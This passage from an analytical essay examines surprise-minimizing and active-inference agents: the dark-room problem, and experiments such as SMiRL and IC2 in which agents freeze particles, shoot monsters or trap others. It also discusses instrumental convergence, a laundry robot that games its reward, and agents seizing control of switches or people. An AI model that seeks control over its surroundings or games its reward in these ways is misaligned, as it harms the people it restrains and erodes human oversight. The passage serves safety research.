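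- The triviality problem is that a theorist can answer the other two by crediting the creature with whatever expectations match its behavior. The theory then fits everything and explains nothing.

The triviality problem is a practical one for engineers. If almost any behavior counts as minimizing surprise, knowing that an agent will minimize surprise does little to help them predict what it will do.

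Sims also considers an easy solution to all three concerns, which is to let some other process drive part of behavior, such as a habit of grabbing rewards when they are near. Brain theorists dislike this because it gives up the idea that one principle explains both perception and action. Engineers don't need to preserve that idea, and Berseth and colleagues used a mixture of this sort when they combined a task reward with a bonus for low surprise. But this solves the problem by adding another drive to surprise minimization.

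### Surprise depends on the model

In *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012), Friston answers the negative problem by distinguishing the entropy of a creature's signals, $H(s)$, from its average surprise under its own model $m$, $H(s \mid m)$. The signals in a dark room hardly vary, so $H(s)$ is low, but the creature minimizes $H(s \mid m)$. Someone who arrives for a football match and finds the stadium empty receives very steady signals and is still surprised. Similarly, a creature that expects a rich environment will find the dark room surprising and leave. Some cave animals have evolved to expect darkness, and they stay in it.

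Sims describes a version of this reply that includes the body. If the brain also predicts internal states such as blood sugar, hunger is a prediction error. Staying in the room reduces surprise from the eyes and ears but increases surprise from inside the body as hunger grows.

Hunger gives a surprise minimizer a reason to leave a dark room only if it keeps expecting food. Suppose a creature expects to go hungry on 10% of days, so that a hungry day carries $\ln 10 = 2.30$ nats of surprise. Suppose also that it gives this expectation the weight of 10 days' experience and keeps learning. After 90 hungry days, it expects hunger (1 + 90)/100 = 91% of the time, so the next hungry day carries only 0.09 nats. Friston's answer is that evolution supplies prior beliefs that define what counts as surprising. For an artificial agent, someone has to build in a signal that plays the part of hunger and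 fix the agent's expectation about it. The agent of Berseth and colleagues takes its expectations from its own recent history, so if it started in a quiet room, Friston's answer would give it no reason to leave.

Thornton objects that if theorists can choose the model freely, the hypothesis becomes "true by definition". Friston accepts that part of it is a tautology and compares it to natural selection, where the fit survive and survival shows fitness. He thinks the theory gains content by explaining how creatures keep surprise low, for instance by inferring the causes of what they sense. He also argues that for any given environment one model has the lowest average free energy, and competition will favor it. Clark replies that someone must first define the environment and the period to average over, and that many animals with different models thrive in the same wood.

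Thornton imagines four camera robots that film a football match. All of them minimize surprise, and they differ only in how they assign probabilities. A blob of pink pixels appears in the corner of the picture.

- MIN1 expects the colors that solid objects usually have in a stadium. It finds pink moderately surprising, moves about to sharpen the edge of the blob, and crashes into a barrier.
- MIN2 judges the picture by its own statistics, finds blobs quite normal, and does nothing.
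- MIN3 expects neighboring pixels to differ. It wanders through the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room.
- MIN4 understands football. It recognizes a pink elephant standing on the pitch and flees.

Clark answers that selection would eliminate robots that film badly, and Friston adds that a designer could do the selecting. This is a fair answer to the objection that the theory allows any behaviour, but it relies on trial and error, because the designer learns what a set of probabilities leads to by watching the robot crash. That method is acceptable for a camera robot but less acceptable for a lorry.

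### An agent that can stay or forage

A small calculation shows where the reason to leave comes from. An agent in a dark room can stay, which always leads to "dark", or forage, which leads to "food" 70% of the time and "cold" 30% of the time. Each outcome tells the agent exactly what state it is in, so ambiguity is zero throughout and the expected free energy $G$ consists only of risk. If the agent's prior preference puts 0.90 on food and 0.05 each on dark and cold, the scores in nats are

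$$G(\text{stay}) = \ln\frac{1}{0.05} = 3.00, \qquad G(\text{forage}) = 0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.90} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.05} = 0.36 .$$

The lower score wins, so the agent forages. Now exchange the preferences for dark and food and leave everything else alone:

$$G(\text{stay}) = \ln\frac{1}{0.90} = 0.11, \qquad G(\text{forage}) = 0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.05} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.05} = 2.38 .$$

This agent stays in the dark room. Both agents have the same world model and predict the same chance of finding food, but the designer assigned 0.90 to a different outcome in each agent's preferences. In this example, those preferences act as a drive and make the other agent leave.

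The example also includes some curiosity. An agent that forages gains 0.61 nats of information by learning whether it has found food or cold, while it learns nothing by staying. If the preferences are equal, at one third each, staying scores 1.10 and foraging 0.49, so the agent leaves even though it doesn't prefer food to the other outcomes. But if the preference for dark rises above about 48%, with food and cold sharing the rest equally, the agent stays, because the 0.61 nats no longer outweigh its preference for dark.

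### Does planning ahead make an agent curious?

In 2020 the psychologists Sun and Firestone revived the dark-room problem. They argued that the usual answers risk making the theory untestable, and that people do things that seem to bring no practical benefit even in the long run, such as riding rollercoasters and reading poetry. Seth, Millidge and colleagues replied in *Curious Inferences* (2020) that an agent has to minimize prediction error over a long period, which requires knowing how its actions will turn out. It should therefore explore now, even if that temporarily raises its errors.

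A long horizon gets an agent out of the room only if staying there is more surprising than living outside. Suppose exploring brings 3 nats of surprise a day for ten days, after which the agent can live outside at 0.5 nats a day. If the room brings 1 nat a day, because the roof leaks now and then, exploring adds 20 nats at first and saves half a nat a day from then on, so the agent breaks even 40 days after it finishes exploring. If the room brings only 0.1 nats a day, exploring always increases total surprise, however far ahead the agent looks. Animals live in a world that would disturb them even if they stayed put, so a long horizon helps them. A program on a well-run server might face as little surprise as an agent in the 0.1-nat room.

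Seth and colleagues also make a more formal argument that doesn't depend on what happens in the room. They say that an agent that plans must minimize expected free energy, which includes an information-gain term that follows from the mathematics "instead of being bolted on ad hoc". This account also leads to testable predictions, for example about where people will look next. They concede that the approach may not explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail, and they defend the free energy principle as a framework for producing hypotheses. That leaves at least some of Sims's positive problem unanswered.

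Three of the four people who signed that letter had examined the same term more skeptically. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, asked what one gets by extending ordinary variational free energy into the future. They wanted the extended quantity to keep two properties, namely that minimizing it improves the agent's beliefs and that it remains an upper bound on surprise. The quantity that meets both conditions, which they call the free energy of the future, differs from expected free energy by exactly the information gain:

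$$G(u) = \mathrm{FEF}(u) - I(x;y \mid u).$$

Expected free energy rewards exploration because its definition subtracts the information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that this term "is present by construction". Subtracting it also makes the bound unreliable, since a very curious agent can lower its expected free energy while moving further from its expected surprise.

In the foraging example, adding the information gain back raises the score for foraging by 0.61. The agent with equal preferences then scores 1.10 for both plans, so its only incentive to leave was the subtracted information gain. The agent that prefers food still leaves, at 0.97 against 3.00. Millidge and colleagues go further. They split the free energy of the future in a way that penalizes information gain, and conclude that such an agent would explore as little as possible. Other terms can offset that penalty, as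 they do in this example, but the agent still gets no credit for learning.

To give curiosity a better foundation, they then propose that the agent minimize the divergence between the future it predicts and the future it wants. This objective does contain the information gain. If the agent's inferences are accurate, it equals the risk term alone, so it gives the same scores in the foraging example. Millidge's doctoral thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), generalizes this. Objectives that match one distribution to another can produce exploration aimed at gaining information, but objectives that only maximize the evidence for a model do not. A defender of active inference can therefore keep the curiosity by starting from a divergence. But "make the future match this distribution" is a different instruction from "avoid surprise", and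 someone has to choose it and supply the distribution.

### Later attempts to derive curiosity

Later work has mostly made that choice more explicit. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) shows that an agent can plan with expected free energy while minimizing only variational free energy, provided its model includes "epistemic priors". One makes a plan more probable if it could lead to many different states. Another favors states in which observations are easy to predict, and a third favors observations that would teach the agent about the unknown parameters of its world. These priors are unusual because their values depend on beliefs the agent is still working out. The resulting objective also penalizes plans that require large changes of belief.

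Nuijten and colleagues tested the method in two mazes and in a grid world where the agent has to find a key and open a door. They report that the epistemic priors are necessary and sufficient for the information-seeking behavior. This gives active inference the unity its supporters wanted, but a designer has to add those priors to get it.

Kouw objects to putting curiosity into the model, because a wish to know something describes a desired result rather than prior knowledge about the world. He instead writes it as a constraint that the plan must provide a certain amount of information. The constraint has no effect when the plan already meets it, and its weight adjusts when the plan does not. This seems safer, because an inspector can read the required amount and an engineer can change it without altering the agent's beliefs.

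Other theoretical results also suggest that an agent gets its curiosity from something a person decided to include. Champion, Grześ and Bowman (2024), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, tried to derive the four common forms of expected free energy from a single definition. They derived all four from a definition that has no known justification, while the justified definition yields only two. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) shows that standard methods can infer an agent's future sensations without using expected free energy. Even a sympathetic presentation, *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025), describes planning as the result of placing a prior over paths that favors low expected free energy.

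*Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) shows how easily the decision can go wrong. Its agent has a "wandering phase" in which it is supposed to improve its world model, but its preferences favor transitions that the model already considers certain. With the conventional rule for choosing actions, the agent would pick the actions it expects to learn least from, and so it would stay in the part of its environment that it knows best. The designers noticed this problem and fixed it simply by setting a scaling parameter so that actions with more expected information gain become more likely.

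### Must the model be accurate?

In *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) use a simulated agent to argue that the puzzle arises mainly from a long-standing but mistaken belief that agents should encode accurate models of the world. If a model's purpose is to guide action, it can be useful even when it is wrong. For example, Buckley's temperature agent leaves a place with a steady temperature of 20 degrees only because its model falsely predicts 4.

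This is a plausible account of simple organisms, but it doesn't remove the need for a drive, because only some errors lead to helpful behavior. An agent that wrongly expected darkness would look for a dark room. The account also creates a serious problem for anyone who wants a core with pluggable drives. In Baltieri and Buckley's picture, the core's inaccuracies are the drives, so an engineer who corrected them would remove the agent's motivation.

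The divergence objective of Millidge and colleagues is a compromise. It uses an accurate model, which the agent learns from experience, and a temporary copy that the designer biases towards preferred outcomes. The agent acts to reduce the difference between the two. The accurate model stays free of preferences, and all the motivation is in the bias, which an engineer can replace.

### An agent that kept choosing "down"

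The best experimental evidence of withdrawal comes from agents with a task to do. Champion, Grześ and colleagues (*Deconstructing deep active inference*, 2023) built agents from neural networks and tested them on a task called dSprites. The agent sees a picture of a square, an ellipse or a heart and can move the shape up, down, left or right. Squares belong in the bottom-left corner and the other two shapes in the bottom-right. When a shape crosses the bottom edge, the agent receives a reward that is positive near the correct corner, negative near the wrong one and zero in the middle. If the shape hasn't crossed after 50 moves, the trial ends with a reward of -1.

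The main agent has a network that infers a hidden state from the picture, another that predicts the next state, and a critic that scores each action. Champion and colleagues trained the critic on five versions of expected free energy. Four combined the reward with some measure of the difference between the predicted state and the state inferred from the next picture, and the fifth used only the reward. They also tried three ways of selecting actions:

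- always taking the action with the best score;
- drawing an action at random, with better scores more likely (softmax);
- taking the best action most of the time and a purely random one otherwise, with random choices becoming rarer during training (epsilon-greedy).

Two of the 15 combinations solved the task within 500,000 training steps. Both used the reward alone, one with the best-score rule and one with epsilon-greedy. Even the reward-only agent failed with softmax, possibly because its scores were so close that its choices were almost random. A standard reinforcement learning agent collected a total reward of about 50,000, while agents acting at random ended at about -7,000.

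The agent with the main version of expected free energy almost always chose "down". Champion and colleagues explain this as a loop. Each time the agent moved a shape down, it gained another example of that movement and got better at predicting the result. This improved the score for "down", so the agent chose it even more often and learned little about the other three actions. The agent got stuck on "down" rather than another action because of the reward. A shape that only moves down crosses the edge at a random position, for an average reward of zero, whereas always moving up, left or right usually means running out of time and losing a point.

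A small amount of the prediction term was enough to cause this. In another test, Champion and colleagues trained agents on reward alone for 200,000 steps, then added 1% of the prediction term to the objective. The reward the agents collected fell sharply.

The term was meant to encourage exploration. The exact formula rewards an agent when an observation changes its beliefs. This implementation instead penalized the difference between the forecast and what the agent then inferred, so the agent minimized prediction error while also seeking reward. Champion and colleagues also ran two simulations using small probability tables instead of networks. In one, the term works as intended and falls as observations become less informative. In the other, where the prior over states shifts, maximizing the term makes the agent lose information.

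These results come from one task and one family of agents, so they don't show that active inference always fails this way. The 2024 journal version of *Deconstructing deep active inference* notes that an earlier active inference agent, built by Fountas and colleagues in 2020, does solve dSprites by searching through possible futures, although Champion and colleagues question the assumptions behind its formula. *R-AIF* (2024) reports higher rewards and success rates than leading alternatives on robot tasks where rewards are rare. An agent's behavior seems to depend on the exact term in its code, and two agents that both "minimize expected free energy" can differ in whether they explore at all.

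### Useless or dangerous

An agent that does nothing useful usually fails before anyone depends on it. Developers would notice within a day that an agent only moves shapes down, and they wouldn't sell it. The agent also has little use for money or influence while it is withdrawn. On this view, the dark room is a commercial problem and, if anything, makes the agent slightly safer.

That is too optimistic when the agent has responsibilities. Suppose an agent monitors a hospital patient, can choose which sensor to read, and is penalized for surprise. On a quiet night it does its job well. In an emergency, the heart monitor becomes the least predictable signal, and the agent can reduce its surprise by reading the wall thermometer instead. It withdraws when its attention matters most, and tests on quiet nights would not reveal this. Thornton's fourth robot has the same fault. It understands the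 match better than the other robots but leaves as soon as something remarkable happens.

A quiet place may also need defending, because power fails and people open doors and switch on lights. An agent that can only hide, as one did in a two-room experiment, has to put up with these disturbances, but a more capable one could try to stop people from causing them.

Replacing surprise minimization with reward maximization does not remove the problem. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out that an agent that maximizes an internal reward will try to stay in any state that provides a lot of it, and that state becomes the agent's dark room. Its example is a laundry robot that earns reward for cleaning dirty clothes and starts soiling clean ones so it can keep washing. Because the robot stays busy, its owner might take a while to notice the problem.

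The remedies also carry risks. Developers who find their agent inactive will add preferences or curiosity until it acts, and it will then lose whatever safety its inactivity provided. In the foraging example, the agent with equal preferences leaves the room for a gamble that ends in cold three times out of ten, because the result will be informative. It would leave just as readily if the gamble risked injuring a bystander instead of ending in cold.

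## Would a surprise minimizer take control of its surroundings?

An agent can hide from surprise only where nothing disturbs it. If its surroundings keep changing on their own, it can also lower its surprise by stopping the changes. *Trust as Extended Control* (2021), which applies active inference to people working with robots, describes action as altering a system's dynamics "to make them more predictable". People do this when they fence a garden against deer or put a roof over a market. This becomes a safety problem when the unpredictable things are people or animals and the agent can stop them.

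### Keeping order in Tetris and Doom

The best-known experiments use SMiRL, in which Berseth and colleagues reward an agent for staying in familiar states. In Tetris, a simple version of the agent tracks how often each cell of the board has been full. Suppose a cell near the top has been empty in 90% of the frames so far. Finding it empty again carries 0.15 bits of surprise, and finding it full carries 3.3 bits. A rising stack fills many such cells, so the agent can avoid surprise by clearing rows, even though it is not directly rewarded for doing so.

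This works because Tetris is an unstable environment, one that produces new situations whatever the player does. Berseth and colleagues measured instability by comparing a surprise minimizer and a novelty seeker with a player that acts at random. In Tetris, the surprise minimizer lowered the entropy of the states it visited by 11.9 relative to random play, while the novelty seeker raised it by only 1.5. In the Atari game Berzerk, the surprise minimizer lowered entropy by only 2.9, while the novelty seeker raised it by 17.2. A surprise minimizer has little disorder to remove in Berzerk, so it has little reason to learn anything.

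The surprise minimizer learned a lot in the unstable games. After 3,000 rounds of training, the Tetris agent played almost perfectly and no longer lost, doing as well as an agent whose reward penalized losing. Agents that sought novelty built increasingly varied patterns of blocks, and their play got worse. In two Doom tasks, the surprise minimizer learned to dodge fireballs thrown by enemies. A simulated humanoid robot learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff, to jump forward on a treadmill that was carrying it backward, and to stay on a pedestal while objects hit it. It learned to walk well on the treadmill only when the experimenters added a reward for novelty.

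Most of this is harmless self-control, and some of it is useful. The haunted house experiment is more relevant to safety because it tests whether the agent will accept surprise now to have less later. Enemies chase the agent through a building. It can escape to a safe room that they can't enter, but the doors on the way are in different places in each episode, so searching for them is surprising. Without help, the agent did not explore enough to find the room. When it was given a bonus for visiting places it had rarely been, it learned to search for the doors, which meant more surprise early in the episode and much less afterward. Taking control of something often causes a disturbance at first, and that would not necessarily deter an agent that plans like this.

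### Butterflies and office workers

Whether a surprise minimizer interferes with moving things can depend on how crowded the world is. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) placed agents in a grid with butterflies that fly at random and disappear when caught. The surprise minimizer caught butterflies because each catch left fewer ways for the scene to vary. In a maze where nothing else moved, it stood still. An agent rewarded for surprise explored the maze and avoided the butterflies.

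Hugessen and colleagues then built an agent that chooses between the two rewards. Before each episode, it picks whichever one has tended to make the entropy of its states differ most from what a random agent would produce. When butterflies were very sparse, it chose to minimize surprise and caught almost all of them. When they were very dense, a random agent caught large numbers anyway, so the adaptive agent made more difference to the entropy by sparing them. It had no built-in preference for catching or sparing butterflies, so what it did with them depended on their density.

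In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) reran the experiment and found a weaker effect. They trained SMiRL 15 times on the small butterfly grid, where it caught an average of 2.71 butterflies per episode, compared with 2.29 for a random walker and 4.11 for an agent rewarded for catching them. In the maze, it almost never found the exit. But they trained for only 250,000 steps, a fortieth as many as Hugessen and colleagues, and even a random agent runs into many butterflies on a 10 by 10 grid. The result is therefore a poor guide to how SMiRL would do with longer training on a larger map.

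Furutanpey and Dustdar propose a different reward, which favors actions that teach the agent how its world works and penalizes randomness that it can't learn to predict:

$$U(s,a) = I(\theta; S' \mid s,a) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(S' \mid s,a,\theta)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the unknown rules of the environment, $S'$ is the next state and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The first term is the information gain that drives a knowledge seeker, so a coin with either two heads or two tails again scores 1 for the first toss and 0 afterward. The penalty is new. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it gives a fair coin a score of −0.5 on every toss, so the agent would leave the coin alone. On this account, the agent is curious at first and prefers predictable results once it has nothing left to learn.

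This agent caught 3.47 butterflies per episode, more than SMiRL did, but apparently for novelty rather than calm. Its measure of novelty included the number of butterflies still alive, so each catch took it to a situation it had seen less often. A designer who replaces surprise minimization with curiosity may therefore get the same behavior for another reason.

A surprise minimizer can also lower its surprise by changing what people do. In *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, an agent sets hourly energy prices for simulated office workers and receives a bonus when their consumption resembles that of earlier days. With a bonus weight of about 0.12, the agent learned good prices in roughly half the usual number of steps, and the workers' habits became more regular. At 0.25 or more, it did worse than an agent with no bonus. The workers moved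 much of their consumption to just before the expensive hours, which would cause harmful peaks if many buildings did it. The agent's control over the workers is mild, and a building manager might welcome it.

### Two rooms

SMiRL scores only what the agent observes, so an agent with a limited view can sometimes avoid surprise by looking away from its source. In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) wanted agents that would also deal with things out of sight. Their example is a goat that wanders out of view. An agent that keeps an estimate of the goat's position becomes less and less sure of it, so it has a reason to find the goat and fence it in.

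Their method, called IC2, gives the agent a world model that turns camera images into a belief $q_t(z)$ about the hidden state $z$ of the world, including objects it can't currently see. The agent also keeps a record $\bar q(z)$, the average of its beliefs so far in the episode. One version of the reward, which they call niche creation, scores the present belief against this record:

$$r_{\text{niche}} = \mathbb{E}_{q_t}\big[\log \bar q(z)\big].$$

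The score is high only if the agent is fairly sure about the state of the world and that state is the usual one. Other versions reward certainty alone or the information gained at each step.

A small example shows why these rewards lead to different behavior. Suppose an object jumps at random among four places, so its position carries 2 bits at each step. The table shows how an agent scores, in bits per step, if it hides, watches the object or freezes it. It assumes that a frozen object has been still for long enough to dominate the record. Lower scores are better in the first three columns, and higher scores are better in the last.

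| The agent | Surprise of observations | Uncertainty of belief | Belief scored against the record | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hides | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| watches the object | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| freezes the object | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only observations count, hiding works as well as freezing the object. An agent whose only goal is certainty can watch the object without interfering, while an agent whose goal is information has a reason to keep it moving. Freezing the object is the best choice when the agent's beliefs are scored against the record.

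The IC2 reward itself is the negative divergence from the record,

$$r_{\text{IC2}} = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q_t(z)\,\|\,\bar q(z)\big],$$

which equals the niche creation reward plus the entropy of the present belief. Rhinehart and colleagues added the entropy to encourage exploration. In the example it would also let an agent off for ignorance: if it never looked, its belief would always be spread evenly over the four places, the record would look the same, and the divergence would be zero. The trained agents did not settle for this.

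The main test used a grid world with two rooms, one empty and one with moving particles. An agent could see only a small square around itself and could "tag" a particle to stop it permanently. The world came in two sizes, 5 by 5 cells with two particles and 15 by 15 cells with five. Each episode lasted 100 steps. Rhinehart and colleagues trained every kind of agent with three different random seeds and tested each trained agent in 50 episodes.

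The results largely followed the pattern in the table. The SMiRL agent, which was scored on its observations, often hid in the empty room and left the particles moving. The agent that was rewarded for gaining information found the particles and watched them without interfering. The IC2 agent sought them out and stopped them. The agent that was rewarded for empowerment looked at the particles a little more often than a random agent but did not control them.

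IC2 agents can do this only if their world model represents the particles. An agent has no reason to look for an object it doesn't know about, so Rhinehart and colleagues trained a second policy to explore wherever the model was inaccurate. When an agent's reward depends on its beliefs, improving its world model gives it more things to bring under control. This complicates the view that engineers can safely improve a world model because the model itself has no goals.

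Two more tests used three-dimensional graphics. In a Doom arena, the agent stands in one place and can turn or shoot while monsters approach. The IC2 agent usually turned steadily in one direction and shot the monsters it found. The information seeker kept a nearby monster in the center of its view and watched it. The niche creation agent tended to shoot the first monsters it saw and then swing its view back and forth over the part of the arena it had just cleared.

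The other test put the agent in a large room with a bouncing box. The IC2 agent usually went up to the box and froze it. An agent rewarded for both niche creation and information pinned the box against a wall, where it kept bouncing in the narrow gap between the wall and the agent. Rhinehart and colleagues suspect the agent left the box moving because the movement still provided some information. So a surprise minimizer that was also rewarded for information still confined the box, though it didn't freeze it.

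According to the paper, if several robots with this reward shared a space, each would probably learn to trap or disable the others. Around living things and without safeguards, "the agent may learn to trap or destroy them", unless it estimated that cooperating would reduce its uncertainty more.

### How strongly must a drive protect a moving object?

Consider an agent that will spend 100 steps near an object that adds 2 bits of surprise per step while it moves. Leaving the object free produces 100 × 2 = 200 bits. Freezing it takes 3 steps, during which it keeps moving, so the total is 3 × 2 = 6 bits. The agent can also hide, which brings the total to zero if only observations count. But if the agent also has to account for its beliefs about unseen things, hiding still leaves 200 bits, and freezing the object saves 194.

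Now suppose a designer adds a drive that gives the agent $v$ points for every step on which the object is free, and that each bit of surprise costs the agent $b$ points. The two plans then score

$$\text{leave it free: } 100v - 200b, \qquad \text{freeze it: } 3v - 6b.$$

The difference is $97(v - 2b)$, so the agent leaves the object alone only if $v$ is greater than $2b$. With $b = 0.5$, the drive must give more than 1 point for each step of freedom. Without such a drive, any positive $b$ makes the agent freeze the object. A passive predictor has $b = 0$, so even the weakest protective drive is enough to make it leave the object alone.

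The required value rises with the object's unpredictability. If a creature adds 10 bits of surprise per step, the drive to protect it needs a value above $10b$, so a drive that protects a houseplant may fail to protect a toddler. A $v$ set in a quiet laboratory could be too small on a busy street.

Whether the agent takes control also depends on how it measures surprise. A train that runs between four stations on a fixed timetable is perfectly predictable to an agent with a good world model. But a record of where the train has been shows it at each station equally often, so an agent that measures surprise against that record registers 2 bits per step, no matter how well it knows the timetable. SMiRL and IC2 both keep records of this kind, which gives them a reason to stop even regular movement. An agent penalized only for what its world model can't predict could let the train run.

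### Active inference and instrumental convergence

SMiRL and IC2 agents control things because their designers made stability the reward. Roman Leventov makes a broader claim, that active inference amounts to instrumental convergence, in which different goals lead to the same means. He starts from the fact that the theory does not specify how far ahead an agent should look when it minimizes expected free energy. An AI might have no fixed lifespan, so this period could be endless. The total expected free energy would then be infinite, but the agent could still make progress by learning to plan further ahead and to carry out its plans more reliably. Both abilities would help it satisfy almost any preference.

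Leventov also has a much more speculative worry that such an agent could come to believe it is above all a minimizer of free energy, and prefer this self-image to the values its designers gave it. He thinks a sufficiently intelligent agent might form that belief just from reading about the theory. He does not know whether advanced AI has to work by active inference, though he thinks ordinary reinforcement learning would probably lead to similar agents.

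The core of the argument holds in a simple case. Suppose an agent's prior preference is 99% for a lamp to be on. Its owner controls the switch and leaves the lamp on 60% of the time. The risk term of expected free energy for leaving the switch alone is

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.99} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.01} = 1.18 \text{ nats.}$$

If the agent takes over the switch and keeps the lamp on 99% of the time, the risk is zero. An agent that preferred the lamp off would also seek control of the switch, although neither agent's preference is about control.

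Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, assigns each goal on a list of commonly cited instrumental goals to curiosity, empowerment or both. Acquiring resources and preventing interference come under empowerment, and self-preservation under both. Kapelko found that every goal on the list fit, but admits that the underlying definition of agency has weak formal grounds and that nobody has a complete list of such goals. The two categories are also so broad that it would be surprising if a useful means to an end fell outside them. The classification shows that describing agents in terms of curiosity and empowerment is compatible with instrumental convergence, but it does not show that a particular agent will seek power.

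Empowerment is also a different aim from low surprise. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, stress that it measures what an agent could do, whether or not the agent ever does it. An agent that can either stop a particle or let it move has up to 1 bit of empowerment from that choice, which it loses once it has stopped the particle for good. An agent that values its options may therefore keep the ability to freeze things without using it. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) similarly treats empowerment and expected free energy as capturing different components of power, and calls for a framework that combines them.

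More general work on power-seeking partly supports Leventov's reading. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses decision theory and finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But the claim may not predict much, because we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. In the lamp example, the switch gives power only to an agent that cares about the lamp. Tarsney finds instrumental convergence more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. This suggests that the weak agents we can study now may be a poor guide to much stronger ones.

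### Cooperation and preferences that forbid control

An agent can also make others predictable by reaching an agreement with them. Hartwig and Peters (2021) argue in *Cooperation and Social Rules Emerging From the Principle of Surprise Minimization* that agents that minimize surprise will cooperate and accept social rules for this reason in some situations but not others. They measure surprise against an agent's goals, so a person who values fairness would be surprised by unfair treatment.

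Suppose two delivery robots meet at a narrow doorway 100 times, and each time it is a coin toss which one goes first. Each robot accumulates 100 bits of surprise. Agreeing that the robot on the left goes first might take 5 bits of negotiation, and locking the other robot out might take 20. Both end the uncertainty, so the robots would choose the agreement because it takes fewer bits. But if one robot became strong enough to lock the other out for 2 bits, it would do that instead. Surprise minimization favors cooperation here only while cooperation takes fewer bits than control, so the agreement is least secure when one side is much more powerful.

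Surprise minimizers can also form orderly groups without restraining each other. Heins, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Collective behavior from surprise minimization*, simulated animals that expect their average distance from their neighbors to settle at a fixed value. Each animal turns toward its neighbors when it senses them drifting away, and turns away when it senses them coming too close. The animals form cohesive, moving groups without a programmed flocking rule, which is a counterexample to the idea that low surprise requires restraining others. However, the animals could only change their own direction, so the simulation does not show what they would do if they could hold a neighbor in place.

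Designers can restrict the agent's options in the same way, or write preferences that count against control. In the lamp example, suppose the agent also has a 99% preference that the owner operates the switch. Taking over then adds $\ln 100 = 4.61$ nats of risk, while leaving the switch alone adds only 0.01. The totals are 4.61 for taking over and 1.19 for leaving the switch alone, so the agent doesn't take over. This protection has a limit, like the threshold of $2b$. If one control panel operates four lamps, each on 60% of the time independently of the others, leaving the panel alone gives a total of 4 × 1.18 + 0.01, or about 4.7 nats. That is more than 4.61, so the agent takes over. A strict rule that excludes such plans would not have this weakness, although the agent would still have to recognize which plans it covers.

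Berseth and colleagues suggest that surprise minimization could be a safeguard, because an agent trained to avoid unusual situations might also avoid the strange strategies that a badly written reward encourages. But such an agent might still do something as unusual as seizing control of a building. The haunted house agent learned to go through unfamiliar situations to reach a calm one, and its record of normal life shifted to match what it saw. The safeguard looks stronger if the agent plans only a short way ahead or if a designer has fixed its record in advance.

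Another option is to make the agent predictable instead of the world. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) combines a task reward with a penalty on the entropy of the agent's own actions, given what it has sensed. The penalty rises when the agent behaves erratically, but not when a child or a dog does. An agent could also avoid unpredictable places. *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization* (2025) describes a grid with hazards and cells where movement is random, which an agent using expected free energy should go around. A detour leaves the cells unchanged. An agent would presumably choose whichever takes less effort, a detour or control, and agents in a grid like this can't remove the randomness.

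All the evidence for control comes from small simulations. The largest two-room world has 225 cells, and Rhinehart and colleagues trained each kind of agent only three times. Control is also very easy in these simulations. Tagging takes a single action and lasts forever, and the particles do not resist, call for help or switch the agent off. People would do all three, and trying to restrain them would make them less predictable for a while. In the freezing example, if a struggle added 500 bits, freezing would be the worse plan over 100 steps, with a total of 506 bits compared with 200 without freezing. Over 1,000 steps, freezing would again be the better plan, with 506 bits compared with 2,000.

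## Can a predictor that chooses no actions still shape the world?

Agents rewarded for low surprise take control because prediction error guides their actions. A designer can avoid this by choosing a passive predictor, which uses its errors only to learn, and leaving every decision to people or a separate planner. Hawkins's comparison with a map supports this choice, since drawing a map doesn't move the town. But people act on forecasts, and their actions can change the predicted event.

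### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Other predictions make the predicted outcome less likely, as when a warning of heavy traffic sends drivers to another road. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) covers both kinds.

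Training normally looks for the model parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss on a fixed body of data. If the model's predictions change the data, the distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ depends on the model, and its average loss in use is

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big].$$

Perdomo and colleagues use "performative risk" for a model's expected error on the data that results from using it. This risk can fall because the model fits the data better or because its predictions make the data easier to fit. They call a model stable if it is the best model for the data it produces, so retraining on that data would leave it unchanged. A stable model does not always have the lowest performative risk.

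Suppose a forecaster publishes the probability of a run on a bank. If it publishes 50% or more, depositors panic and a run follows with probability 0.95. If it publishes a lower figure, the probability is 0.2. Both 95% and 20% are therefore accurate forecasts once published. Their expected losses, measured as average surprise, are

$$-0.95\log_2 0.95 - 0.05\log_2 0.05 = 0.29 \text{ bits}, \qquad -0.2\log_2 0.2 - 0.8\log_2 0.8 = 0.72 \text{ bits}.$$

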